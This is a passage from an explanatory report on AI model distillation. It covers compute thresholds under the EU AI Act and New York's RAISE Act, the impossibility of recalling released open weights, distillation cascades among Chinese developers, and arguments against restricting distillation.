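| Pretraining the student's base model | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| Generating 100,000 traces | 6.4 × 10²⁰ |
| Fine-tuning the student (three passes) | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |

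The teacher's training compute is well over the European threshold. The student's total compute, including what was used to generate its training text, is about a fourteenth of the threshold. A student pretrained on the same amount of text would need about 110 billion active parameters to cross it.

The EU's rules count computation spent on synthetic data. Recital 111 of the AI Act, part of its explanatory introduction, lists "pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning" among the activities to include. In the example, synthetic data adds less than 0.1% to the student's total. The recital doesn't list the teacher's training, which took far more computation. A developer that buys its traces through an API may also be unable to calculate how much computation went into generating them, because most companies don't publish the size of their models.

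A developer that starts from someone else's open-weight model has even less computation to count. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. In the example, generating the traces and fine-tuning the student would use about a thousandth of the original's training computation.

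One remedy is to mention distillation explicitly in the law. When New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before later amendments, the bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. It also covered any model distilled from one of these if the computation for the new model cost more than $5 million. The example student model would have fallen below that limit, because its base model cost $1.25 million to pretrain and the traces and fine-tuning cost $8,200. A limit low enough to cover it would also have covered many harmless models made by students and small companies.

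Another remedy is to judge a model by what it can do. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, using criteria such as its benchmark results and number of users. This approach suits distilled models better, but someone has to notice and test them first. The gap in coverage matters more for narrow, dangerous skills than for general assistants. A small student lacks much of its teacher's knowledge, but it could still learn a skill such as writing attack code without reaching any threshold.

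### Why nobody can recall released weights

All these measures work better before a developer publishes a student's weights than afterwards. A company that offers a model through an API can withdraw it by switching off its servers. Published weights are ordinary files, and each copy runs on its owner's machine without contacting the developer. The developer can delete the download page or withdraw the licence, but existing copies will still work. Meta, for example, couldn't retrieve the copies of LLaMA that leaked in 2023.

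The House committees compare this with the effort to remove equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE from American telephone networks, for which Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme. An inspector can find a radio on a mobile phone mast, but a model is harder to trace because a company can download it, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without anyone else knowing where it came from. The committees investigated the use of Chinese open-weight models at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the developer of the Cursor programming tool. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that these companies used the models for customer assistance, programming and taking inventory.

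An open-weight student model can also serve as a teacher. If a developer distils Claude without permission and publishes the result, other developers can train on the published model's output, or on its full probabilities, without using Anthropic's API or breaking Anthropic's terms. Just Security describes a "distillation cascade" of this kind among Chinese developers and notes that sanctions on particular companies can't easily stop it. By the time investigators identify the original distiller, dozens of other models may have acquired its model's abilities.

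Sanctions could also disrupt American businesses that have already adopted the models. If the government froze a Chinese developer's property, a company that had built a product on that developer's weights might not know whether it could legally keep using them. Just Security recommends long transition periods and general licences for such cases.

### The case against restriction

Restrictions on distillation could hold back research that has nothing to do with China. Alpaca, s1 and the False Promise study all depended on text from commercial models, and so did experiments by Allouah and colleagues on defending models against copying. Broad rules would make such work legally risky, and university groups can't afford the lawyers to find out what the rules allow. 何 reports that there have been calls for H.R. 8283 to explicitly protect open-source development and safety research.

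Competition is another concern. A general-purpose model can write, program, translate and answer questions, so almost any new AI product competes with it in some way. If a few companies own the strongest models and can forbid customers to use the output to build competing ones, they can use their contracts to protect their position. Many economists would accept some of this protection to encourage investment, since rivals could otherwise free-ride on it. But governments that enforce those contracts with sanctions must also decide how much protection to allow.

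Cheaper models also have many satisfied users in the United States. China's commerce ministry says that nearly 200 American start-ups have urged the US government not to cut off access to Chinese open models. The House committees, which want companies to stop using these models, acknowledge that the United States has no open-weight alternative that competes on price and performance, and their first group of recommendations is about building one.

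China's government also accuses the Americans of a double standard. CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) quotes the commerce ministry as saying that "many American artificial intelligence enterprises have distilled Chinese models". Even if that is true, the two cases may differ, because DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that expressly allows others to distil it, so an American company that distils R1 breaks no agreement. The comparison is a fairer reply to those who object to distillation itself.

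A more awkward objection is that American companies forbid others to train on their models' output without permission, though they trained those models on an enormous amount of writing by people who never gave permission. Many of those people have sued. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case brought by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had ruled that training on books was fair use, an exception to copyright, but that keeping a library of pirated copies wasn't.

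The companies can answer that the distillers, unlike someone reading a public web page, lied about who they were and broke terms they had accepted. That is a good argument against fraudulent accounts, but a much weaker one against a developer that trains on AI-written text it found on the web, as the companies themselves do with human writing. The narrower definition reported by 何 follows this distinction by requiring both account fraud and systematic extraction. It would not cover researchers or ordinary customers. It also would not cover a developer that distils a published student model that someone else trained through fraud, so it couldn't stop the copying from spreading once the first student's weights were public.
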